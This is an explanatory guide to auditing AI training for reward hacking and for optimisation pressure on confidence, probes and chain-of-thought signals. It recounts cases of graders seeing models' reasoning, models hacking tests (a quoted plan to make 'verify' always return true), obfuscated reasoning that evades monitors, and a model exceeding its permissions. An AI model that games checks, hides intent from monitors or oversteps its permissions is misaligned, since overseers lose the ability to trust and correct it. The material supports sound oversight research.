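# Auditing AI training for reward hacking and harmful gradients on internal-state signals

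## Internal-state signals, rewards and gradients: what an auditor needs to know

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score usually depends on the outcome, such as whether the model's code passed its tests or its answer matched the key. Some training methods also use *internal-state signals*, which are numbers derived from the model's own confidence, activations, written reasoning or self-assessment rather than from the outcome of its work. Some of these methods reward the model for being confident, for example, and others penalise it for what a classifier finds in its activations.

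An internal-state signal can improve during training even if what it is meant to measure does not. For example, a model can become more confident without being right more often, or a deception detector can stop flagging a model that still deceives. An auditor tries to determine whether this happened and whether the detectors used to monitor the model still work after training.

### How a reward changes a language model

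A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens. The model is called a *policy* when it is treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

Training repeats a loop. The procedure first draws a question from a dataset and samples several complete attempts, or *rollouts*, from the policy. A scoring rule gives each rollout a number, the *reward*. The procedure then compares that reward with a baseline, often the average for the same question, to get the rollout's *advantage*, which is positive if the reward is above the baseline and negative if it is below. Finally, it changes the model's parameters slightly. Developers save copies of the model, or *checkpoints*, during training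 and pick one to keep at the end.

The size and direction of each change come from the policy gradient, in a form that researchers call REINFORCE. In the notation of Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mathcal{D},\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)\right]$$

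Here θ stands for all the model's parameters and J(θ) for the average reward the model earns. The symbol ∇ with subscript θ is the gradient, which gives how fast the quantity written after it changes as each parameter changes. A question q comes from the dataset D, a is a rollout, and π(a | q) is the probability the policy gives that rollout. Â is the advantage, and E is an average over many questions and rollouts. The formula takes the parameter change that would make each rollout more probable, multiplies it by how much better than usual the rollout was, and averages the results.

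The logarithm lets a trainer estimate the gradient of average reward from a handful of sampled answers. Average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of probability times reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of that sum is also an average over the model's answers. The trainer doesn't have to differentiate the reward, which enters as a plain number and can come from a test suite or a human's thumbs-up. However, a score computed from the model's own activations can also carry gradient directly into them.

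A popular variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of a group of rollouts for the same question from that rollout's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight rollouts on a hard problem fail honestly and earn 0, while one finds a trick that earns 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the trick gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each honest failure gets about −0.38. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare exploit on a hard problem unusually strongly.

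### Four families of internal-state signal

Confidence is the cheapest to compute, since the probabilities are already there. One common measure is *entropy*, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid o_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid o_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, given the text so far. If two tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms); if one of the two has a probability of 99%, it is 0.06. A training method might reward low entropy averaged over the answer. Another measure is sequence surprisal, the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Agreement is closely related to both, and a method can use it by sampling many answers and rewarding those that match the majority. Yang and colleagues warn that different measures of uncertainty may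 rank outputs differently, so "we rewarded confidence" is too vague an entry for an auditor to accept. They also caution against reading any of these numbers as a probability of being correct. Rewards of this kind can reinforce mistakes that the model's samples share, and can even cause a collapse in which the model is certain and wrong.

Other signals are read from activations inside the network. An *activation* is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token, often thousands of numbers long. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses this vector to predict whether a concept is present. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Another way to build a probe is to subtract the average activation on examples that don't show the concept from the average on examples that do, then measure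 how far a new activation lies along the resulting direction.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) gives a concrete case of a probe in a reward. The policy writes code, and visible tests set the ordinary reward, less a small charge for length. One version of the training then uses

$$R^{\text{train}}_i=R^{\text{env}}_i-\alpha\,q_\phi(h_{\text{last},i})$$

where the first term on the right is that ordinary reward for rollout i, h is an activation at layer 29, q is the score of a frozen probe for hacking, and α sets how heavily the score counts. The same probe score also goes straight into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. There is an odd detail in where the probe looks. After the model has finished, the software appends a fixed question about whether it responded truthfully, and a fixed "Yes", and takes the activation there. The signal thus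 scores a position in the text that the model did not write.

The *reader* is the probe, direction or model that turns activations or text into a training score. It doesn't have to run on the model being trained. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists three options: the current policy, a frozen copy of its starting state, or a separate model that receives only the text.

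The *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that many current models write before answering, also counts as an internal-state signal, even though anyone can read it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If a grader sees the text when assigning reward, the text becomes a training target. This can happen by accident, as it did in a case OpenAI investigated in its own reinforcement learning. Redwood Research, an outside group that saw OpenAI's draft before publication, reviewed that investigation in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

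The remaining signals are the model's own grades and reports. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" (2024) describes a method in which one model writes several responses, scores them, and then trains on pairs made of its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Some other methods exclude self-reports. ZeroGUI, which trains agents to operate computer screens, gives its evaluator screenshots but not the agent's claim to have succeeded, and the agent gets credit only if the evaluator reaches the same verdict on repeated queries.

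### Why developers use them

One reason to use a signal from inside the model is that it costs almost nothing per rollout, while labels can be expensive or unavailable. A new maths problem needs a known answer, and a new coding task needs tests. These are expensive in expert fields, and an essay may have no single right answer. Yang and colleagues add that human checking costs more as the reasoning gets longer, and that checkers may need a model's help on tasks near the limit of expertise.

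The other reason is that outcomes reveal little about method. Fel and colleagues give the example of two policies that pass a benchmark, one by solving the task and one by reading the unit tests. Both may earn the same reward, so training may not favor either one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reaches the correct conclusion. A score on activations or reasoning can distinguish such cases, at least at first. But as Fel and colleagues acknowledge, training on that score optimizes against the same instrument people use to observe the model.

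A model's *monitorability* is how well an observer can detect its misbehaviour from its reasoning or activations. The usual measure of a single detector is *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, ten rollouts that cheat and ten that don't form a hundred pairs of one cheating and one non-cheating rollout. If the cheating rollout has the higher score in 85 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it can hide a practical failure. If training lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold may never go off again.

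### Reward hacking

Training nearly always maximises a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the result people want. *Reward hacking* is earning a high proxy reward without achieving that result. A survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reproduces an example from the training of OpenAI's models. In its chain of thought on a coding task, a model wrote: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." A function called "verify" should check something, but a version that always returns true checks nothing and still passes any test that expects "true".

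Wang and colleagues measure the mismatch as a *proxy gap*, the true value of an output minus its proxy reward. If passing the tests earns 1 and the fake function is worth 0, the gap is −1. They define hacking as training that systematically moves probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while degrading the true objective. That is narrower than the definition above. A model that could never do the task and then learned to fake it wouldn't count, because its true performance didn't get worse, but an auditor would still want to know about it.

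*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects figures from several groups on how common reward hacking now is. METR, an independent evaluator, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it. The research group Transluce studied real coding sessions and found high rates of models overstating their success or weakening review, with close to 2% of the transcripts rated severe. These figures suggest that reward hacking is not rare, but they can't be combined into a general rate, because one is a share of attempts, another a share of successes and the third a share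 of user sessions, and because some benchmarks are easier to cheat on than others.

Studies disagree on whether stronger models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. The ImpossibleBench study found the same, except for Claude models, while SpecBench found that stronger models hack less. Telling a model not to hack does little to prevent it. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reprints, a model hacked in 80% of runs under the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

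Reinforcement learning isn't required either. Rogero cites a pneumonia classifier, trained on labelled scans, that learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from because some hospitals had more pneumonia. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. An auditor therefore needs to look beyond the reward function. *Optimisation pressure* is any influence a signal has on which model training produces, whether through reward, loss, data filtering or the choice of checkpoint. A team that always keeps the checkpoint with the lowest probe score has applied optimisation pressure to the probe, even if the probe was never part of the reward.

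### What "pathological gradient" means

"Harmful gradient" has no settled meaning. Here it means an update that improves a signal without improving what the signal stands for, or while making it worse. The closest published match is *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a preliminary workshop study by Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026). They attribute reward hacking to updates that drift into directions that raise the proxy reward but are out of line with true performance. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps. True reward, measured with the loophole closed, peaked at 0.505 but was 0.190 after one pass through the data and zero after two.

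Other researchers use similar words for other things. *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* (2020) concerns networks that solve differential equations, where one part of the loss can produce much larger gradients than another and dominate training. *QGPINNs* (2026) still uses the term this way, in a procedure for "gradient pathology balancing". In work on language models, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a "pathological training dynamic" in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, in which the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them assign increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. They attribute this to distorted weights on individual tokens and distinguish it from reward hacking, which they attribute to exploitable verifiers.

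Gradients can also explode or vanish because of plain numerical faults. A gradient reaches the early layers of a deep network through a long chain of multiplications, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains why the products of such chains tend to become very large or very small. Over a hundred layers, a factor of 1.1 per layer multiplies to nearly 14,000, while a factor of 0.9 leaves less than 0.00003. Reinforcement learning adds other causes. *SimpleTIR* (2025) traces exploding gradients in models that use tools over many turns to tokens that were very unlikely under the old policy, since even a small update can multiply their probability many times over. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected gradient for a question vanishes when its rollouts earn nearly the same reward,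 even if that reward is poor.

Faults like these show up in a log of gradient sizes. A gradient that is pathological in the working sense, however, may have an ordinary size, and the training curve may look excellent. The fault lies in the relation between the signal and its target, so an auditor can't identify it from the update alone and needs a separate measurement of the target.

### Auditing the process and auditing the model

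Rogero recounts that several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI attributed to a reward model for a "Nerdy" persona that gave higher scores to outputs with such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on outputs from the trained ones. Anyone chatting with the model could notice the goblins, but tracing them to the reward model required access to how OpenAI had trained it. This reward scored finished text, so it was not an internal-state signal, but the same reasoning applies to rewards that are.

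An audit of the training process examines code, logs, reward definitions, data filters and saved checkpoints. It can show that a signal entered training and how, but a signal's presence in the reward does not prove that the model learned to game it. An audit of the finished model tests behaviour, activations and monitors. It can detect hacking or a broken detector, but often can't identify the cause. The most useful tool for this second kind of audit is a *held-out monitor*, a detector that had no influence on training and can therefore provide an independent check.

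If the records exist, the auditor starts with them, traces whether an internal-state signal entered training, and measures how strong the pressure was. The auditor then works out how the gradient carried the signal into the model, and checks rewards based on confidence or self-grading for the failures specific to them. Next, the auditor runs diagnostics on the gradients and then the activations, and re-tests the monitors on the trained model. If the records are missing, the auditor has to work from the finished model alone. In either case, the last step is to write up the finding.

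## Tracing whether an internal signal entered training

A design document records what a team intended a grader to receive, which may differ from what the grader received. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the company does not train against any monitor that reads a model's reasoning or activations, but lists two exceptions for Claude Mythos Preview. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of the fine-tuning text, and a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes.

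An auditor can look for such cases in five steps, starting with an inventory of everything that shaped the model and ending with a count of affected episodes. Developers have reported doing parts of this, but the rest is still only proposed.

### From an inventory to a count

The inventory lists every reward function, grader, loss term, data filter and rule for choosing a checkpoint. It should come from the configuration that actually ran, because many teams may write training environments (tasks together with the code that scores them) and no one person may know them all. Anthropic has reported a related check, in which it examines environments before training for reward hacks and for prompts that don't match their rewards. It fixed numerous problems this way, but it hasn't measured how well the process works and knows that some bad environments got through. Anthropic doesn't list exposed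 reasoning among the faults this check targets, so a full inventory of internal-state signals is a proposal.

For each entry, the auditor then needs logs of the exact input that the grader or reader received. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) proposes reading 100 randomly chosen inputs to the reward functions and reward models. Whoever reads them has to know that reasoning isn't supposed to be there, because an input that contains it otherwise looks like a complete transcript.

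How much can 100 inputs reveal? If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance that n random inputs include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 8% of grader inputs contain the signal, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.01% do, the chance falls to about 1%, and the auditor would need about 30,000 inputs to raise it to 95%. Sampling by environment should require fewer inputs, because the code that assembles a grader's input is often the same for every episode in an environment. Two or three inputs from each environment would then catch a fault that a random sample of all episodes would probably miss.

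If the logs keep each rollout's reasoning separately, software can also search for long runs of words from that reasoning in what the grader received. Matching words is safer than looking for the tags that mark off the reasoning, because formatting code may strip the tags and leave the text. Redwood Research notes that models sometimes do their thinking in the final output, which the grader is supposed to see, so the program should ignore passages that also appear there to avoid false alarms. The search would find no match if the grader received only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI built an automated system of this general kind to detect training on the chain of thought and, as Redwood recounts, discovered its own accidental grading by scanning past runs with it.

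Activation scores are harder to search for because a probe's output is only a number. One option is to recompute each reward from the outcome alone and check whether it differs from the reward used in training. In the coding experiment described earlier, where training subtracted a multiple of a probe's score from the ordinary reward, the difference would vary with that score. A score that enters only through the loss creates no such difference, so the auditor has to inspect the training code for it.

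The fourth step is an experiment proposed by Redwood, in which the auditor takes random rollouts, alters only the reasoning, and checks whether the reward changes. Graders that are language models may score the same text differently each time, so the auditor first scores unaltered rollouts twice to measure how much the reward varies by chance. Suppose repeated scores of the same text have a standard deviation of 0.05. A shift of 0.01 would be too small to detect in one rollout. But if the auditor scores 1,000 rollouts once with the original reasoning and once with the altered version, an average shift of 0.01 is about four and a half standard errors from zero.

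A planted sentence such as "I'll hard-code the expected value" is a better test than a nonsense word, because a grader might well mark the sentence down, whereas the nonsense word may reach the grader without affecting the score. Comparing this experiment with the text search also separates exposure (the grader received the reasoning) from influence (the reasoning affected the score). For example, code that compares a finished file with an answer key could receive the reasoning and ignore it, in which case the reward would put no pressure on the reasoning. Anthropic's 8% figure measures exposure. But in some of those episodes the recipient was a preference model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer, and Anthropic accepts that the error would have applied some supervision to the reasoning.

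Finally, the auditor counts affected episodes by stage of training. Anthropic instead divided its count by subject, and the error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and technical environments. The stage matters because, as Redwood points out, a few exposures near the end of training could plausibly still affect behaviour. Redwood suggests directing some of the inspection at such influential periods. The auditor also needs to state whether the count is out of all episodes generated or only those trained on, since the two totals can differ.

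### How Anthropic's exposures came to light

The earliest known case involved Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) finalised a pilot risk report on the model on 26 October 2025, with METR as outside reviewer. Redwood cites the report as evidence that graders had been able to see Opus 4's reasoning. According to Redwood, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities, since Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid training on reasoning. Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clearing this up, so outside review probably helped. A search of the inputs would have found the reasoning, but would not have shown whether anyone regarded its presence as a mistake.

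A technical error then affected Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood says it involved less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process at that point. In the system card released with the model, Anthropic also reported no clear instances of deceptive or egregiously unfaithful reasoning text in its behavioural investigations. This is weak evidence that the reasoning was not exposed to training, since training on the reasoning could itself make the text appear free of these problems.

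The much larger error in Mythos Preview, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, became public on 7 April 2026. In its passages on the error, Anthropic doesn't explain how or when it was discovered. Outside testers already had an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, so more than two months probably passed between the first affected training and disclosure.

During that period, Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts for Mythos Preview, and researchers repeatedly read the summaries. The review looked for surprising or worrying behaviour by the model, but the fault was in what the reward code received, which a reviewer could miss no matter how many transcripts they read.

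Anthropic disclosed more in a risk report. It published the report, which covers the period to 15 July, on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimates of the share of trained-on episodes with leaked reasoning. The right-hand column below applies the formula above to those estimates.

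| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning | Chance that 100 random inputs include one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% given in April. The denominators may differ, since the August figure is for episodes that were trained on and the April figure is for episodes of reinforcement learning, or Anthropic may have revised its estimate. The figure for Opus 4.6 also corrects Redwood's review of the OpenAI case, which applied the 8% to all three models.

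These later numbers also weaken part of Redwood's criticism. Redwood estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. But if only 0.2% of the Opus 4.6 episodes leaked, reading 100 random inputs would probably have missed it. Redwood also proposed altering the reasoning at scale, which could have caught the leak, so a version of the criticism still holds. Redwood speculates that the problem arose because many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking all the environments.

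Redwood judged the process inadequate and said that similar lapses could be disastrous with more capable models. It didn't extend this criticism to all of Anthropic's safety work, since the company relied little on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had previously believed almost all the leaks were gone, "only to discover additional sources of CoT leakage in further analysis". This gives thezvi a reason to doubt that the latest fix is complete. Webull reports that Anthropic calls the 2.7% figure a lower bound and that new controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%. Confirming such a rate by hand would be laborious, because at exactly 0.1% an auditor would need to check about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

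In April Anthropic said it didn't know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi's summary, the company believed that the leaks had substantially damaged monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. It pointed to SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task undetected. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate had risen from about 0% in previous models to about 3.8%. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, so the result alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from the leaks and how much from greater skill.

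### Pressure that leaves no line in the reward code

One of Redwood's contributors guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and suspects ordinary rewards for outputs instead. If a model doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer, training that makes the answer look good can also change the reasoning, even if no grader receives it.

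*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reports this spillover in early experiments that trained language models by reinforcement learning in toy environments. When the reward penalised some property of the output, that property also disappeared from the chain of thought, even when it was relevant to completing the task. In one example, the penalty applied when a model's output mentioned that it had completed the task by a certain form of cheating, and the reasoning then stopped mentioning this too. These results show that the route exists, but not how strong it is in a production model trained on many kinds of task.

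A search of grader inputs would find nothing wrong in such a case. The auditor can instead return to the inventory and mark every penalty on an output that discusses misconduct, especially where cheating still earns the task reward. Anthropic took a related precaution after early users of Mythos Preview inside the company saw it exceed its permissions. The company added environments that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for completing the task, so the model would gain nothing by doing the same thing more covertly. A separate test would be needed to determine whether the penalties still affected the reasoning.

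A model can also inherit the effects of training pressure from earlier models. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic fine-tuned it on transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model could learn this habit from the transcripts even if the current reward code gives it no such incentive. Redwood raises the same concern about future models, which could partly inherit obfuscated reasoning if they are trained on transcripts from the exposed models. Tracing this requires a record of which model wrote each fine-tuning transcript and what that model's training had rewarded, which a search of reward inputs does not provide.

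A data filter affects training through the examples it removes. Suppose that 100 transcripts in a fine-tuning set contain cheating, and that the model states its plan to cheat in its reasoning in 80 of them. A filter that reads the reasoning removes 72 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20. Only 26 transcripts with cheating remain, but 18 of them give no sign of it in the reasoning, which raises the silent share from 20% to 69%. A model trained to imitate this set sees less cheating, but most of what it sees is cheating that a monitor reading the reasoning would be likely to miss.

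Anthropic says it treats monitoring during training, auditing and deployment monitoring as a test set, which it doesn't train against. When staff find a problem through one of these, they build a small, fixed evaluation that recreates it, adjust their remedy against that evaluation, and train on data from a third source. This limits how much a model can learn about the monitor, though Anthropic acknowledges that the monitors' findings still inform training indirectly. But Anthropic also uses its reinforcement learning monitoring tools to filter fine-tuning data. A tool that helps decide which transcripts a model learns from has exerted optimisation pressure, so an auditor should not accept it as a held-out monitor for that model.

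Choosing a checkpoint by its probe score can have a similar effect without changing any parameters. If ten checkpoints are equally prone to deception and their probe scores differ only through random noise, the lowest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. A team that picks that checkpoint gets a better score without any change in the model's behaviour. Evidence of this selection would be in evaluation logs and release decisions, so those records belong in the inventory.

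Self-reports can also enter training through the loss. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built some environments that began with misbehaviour already written into the model's turn, and trained the model to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used a dataset meant to teach models to report such conduct. In this kind of fine-tuning, each turn has a weight that determines whether the model learns to produce it or only uses it as context. Anthropic says, in a passage thezvi quotes, that a bug gave every assistant turn a weight of 1, which taught the model to misbehave as well as to report the misbehaviour. The affected version continued harmful behaviour written into its turn about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before it had introduced the dataset.

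Both cases concern reports of conduct rather than of inner states such as confidence or distress, but the same check would apply to both kinds of report. An inventory that recorded only the dataset's name and purpose would not have revealed the mistake, which was in the weights attached to the turns.

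## Measuring how strong the pressure was

A count of affected episodes gives only an upper bound on the optimisation pressure, because a grader may ignore the reasoning it receives. The strength of the pressure matters because strong pressure on reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported. Much less is known about the effects of weak pressure.

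An auditor can compare a grader that sees the internal signal with one that doesn't, compare the model's monitorability before and after the affected stage, or rerun the training without the exposure. OpenAI did all three in 2026, after it found that some of its graders, language models whose scores fed into the reward, had read the chains of thought of models in training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

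OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research mostly agreed. Redwood's reviewer thought the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. That figure is one person's judgement about concern, not an estimate that risk fell by 80%.

### Comparing two graders

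The auditor takes a sample of rollouts from the affected stage and scores each one twice, with the reasoning and without it, keeping everything else the same. Redwood suggests dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of reward during training:

$$s=\frac{\operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{with}}-r_{\text{without}})}{\operatorname{SD}(r)}$$

Dividing the shift by the normal variation in rewards shows how large it is for the purposes of training. A shift of 0.1 is large if rewards normally vary by 0.1 and negligible if they vary by 10.

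Showing a grader the reasoning can have a very large effect. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had language models judge the small model Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The table shows how often three of the judges accepted an answer. Its last column divides the change by the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward whose pass rate is the one in the second column.

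| Judge | Accepted without reasoning | Accepted with reasoning | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | +0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | −0.49 |

Fluent reasoning persuaded the weak judge to accept wrong answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in the reasoning and became stricter. An auditor who knows only that a grader saw the reasoning can't predict whether it made the grader more lenient or stricter, and so has to test the grader the developer used.

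The average can also mislead. On a set of school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate rose by only 4.8 percentage points when it saw the reasoning. But Tu and colleagues also report that the strong judge switched to rejecting a correct answer in 14% of cases, so at least 18.8% of its verdicts must have moved the other way. About a third of the verdicts changed, and most of the changes cancelled out. (Some of them would have happened anyway, since the judges ran with some randomness.)

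The average difference can also overstate the pressure. Suppose a grader takes half a point off every rollout when it is shown the reasoning. The average difference is large, but the training procedure subtracts the average reward for each question, so the deduction cancels out and puts no pressure on the model. The pressure depends on how much the effect varies between rollouts for the same question. An auditor should therefore report the standard deviation of the differences as well as their mean, after accounting for how much the grader's scores vary when it scores the same text twice.

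### How small an effect the comparison can detect

OpenAI found that graders who saw the reasoning agreed with graders who didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. This rules out an effect as large as those in the table, but not a small one, because graders disagree for many reasons. Redwood's reviewer thought that two such prompts could plausibly produce different scores 3% of the time, in which case the comparison might not detect the reasoning changing a further 1% of scores.

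The 3% was a guess, but measurements of other graders make it look reasonable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran judges ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the sampling temperature at zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. Gemini 2.5 Pro still flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that newer models' single verdicts on the MT-Bench benchmark differed from the judge's own majority verdict 3.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Swapping the order of the two answers being compared changed 11.4% of GPT-5.4's verdicts.

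How many rollouts would an auditor need? Let p be the rate at which equivalent graders disagree and δ the extra disagreement that the reasoning causes. For δ to equal two standard errors, the number of comparisons must be

$$n=\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

With p = 0.03, this comes to about 1,200 comparisons for δ = 0.01 and about 116,000 for δ = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. Both figures assume the auditor knows the 3% exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from another sample of the same size, the two errors combine and each sample needs to be about twice as large. Even then, the estimate of a true 0.1-point effect would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. To catch the effect 80% of the time, the auditor would need to roughly double the number of comparisons again.

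More data doesn't help if the baseline is unclear. If one pair of equivalent prompts disagrees 2.5% of the time and another pair 3.5%, it's unclear which pair the reasoning should be compared with. A grader with a lower flip rate would help more. At Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate of 0.13%, the same formula gives about 5,200 comparisons to detect an extra 0.1 percentage points.

Planting sentences in the reasoning, as in the tracing stage, would take even less compute. If a grader reliably penalizes admissions of bad intent, a few dozen planted admissions would reveal it, even if real ones are so rare that a random sample of 100,000 rollouts would contain only a few. But the auditor has to think of the right thing to test.

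### Monitorability before and after

A second measurement tests the model instead of the grader. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes and releases part of the test suite that OpenAI uses for this. In each test, a separate model, the monitor, tries to predict something about the tested model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The prediction can fail because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor can't interpret it. The chain of thought doesn't need to include every step, though. For example, a model that multiplies long numbers may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4 without making the prediction harder, as long as the monitor can fill it in.

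*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of these tests and sorts them into three types. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint towards a particular answer, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task, such as the theorems used in a proof. Outcome-property tests check whether the reasoning predicts a property of the final response.

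The main metric is g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its basic form as the share of true cases that the monitor flags (the true positive rate) times the share of other cases that it doesn't flag (the true negative rate). A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random can't score more than 0.25 in this basic form.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the calculation. Let X be 1 if the hint is present, Y be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer, and Z be 1 if the monitor judges that the hint influenced it. The total effect of the hint is

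$$\mathrm{TE}=\Pr(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1)-\Pr(Y{=}1\mid X{=}0)$$

Dividing this by the rate of hinted answers when the hint is present gives a lower bound on the share of those answers that the hint caused:

$$R_{\text{effect}}=\frac{\mathrm{TE}}{\Pr(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1)}$$

A good monitor should flag at least that share, so the true positive rate becomes

$$\mathrm{TPR}=\min\left(1,\frac{\Pr(Z{=}1\mid X{=}1,Y{=}1)}{R_{\text{effect}}}\right)$$

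Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 50% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. The total effect is 0.3, and the hint caused at least 60% of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags 45% of the hinted answers, its true positive rate is 0.45 divided by 0.6, or 0.75. With a true negative rate of 0.9, g-mean² is about 0.68.

The adjustment makes the score depend on how strongly the hint affects the model's answers. If the hint caused only 10% of the hinted answers, a monitor that flagged one transcript in ten at random would get a perfect true positive rate and a true negative rate of 0.9. Training can change how susceptible a model is to hints, so an auditor who compares scores from two checkpoints should also compare the hint's total effect at each.

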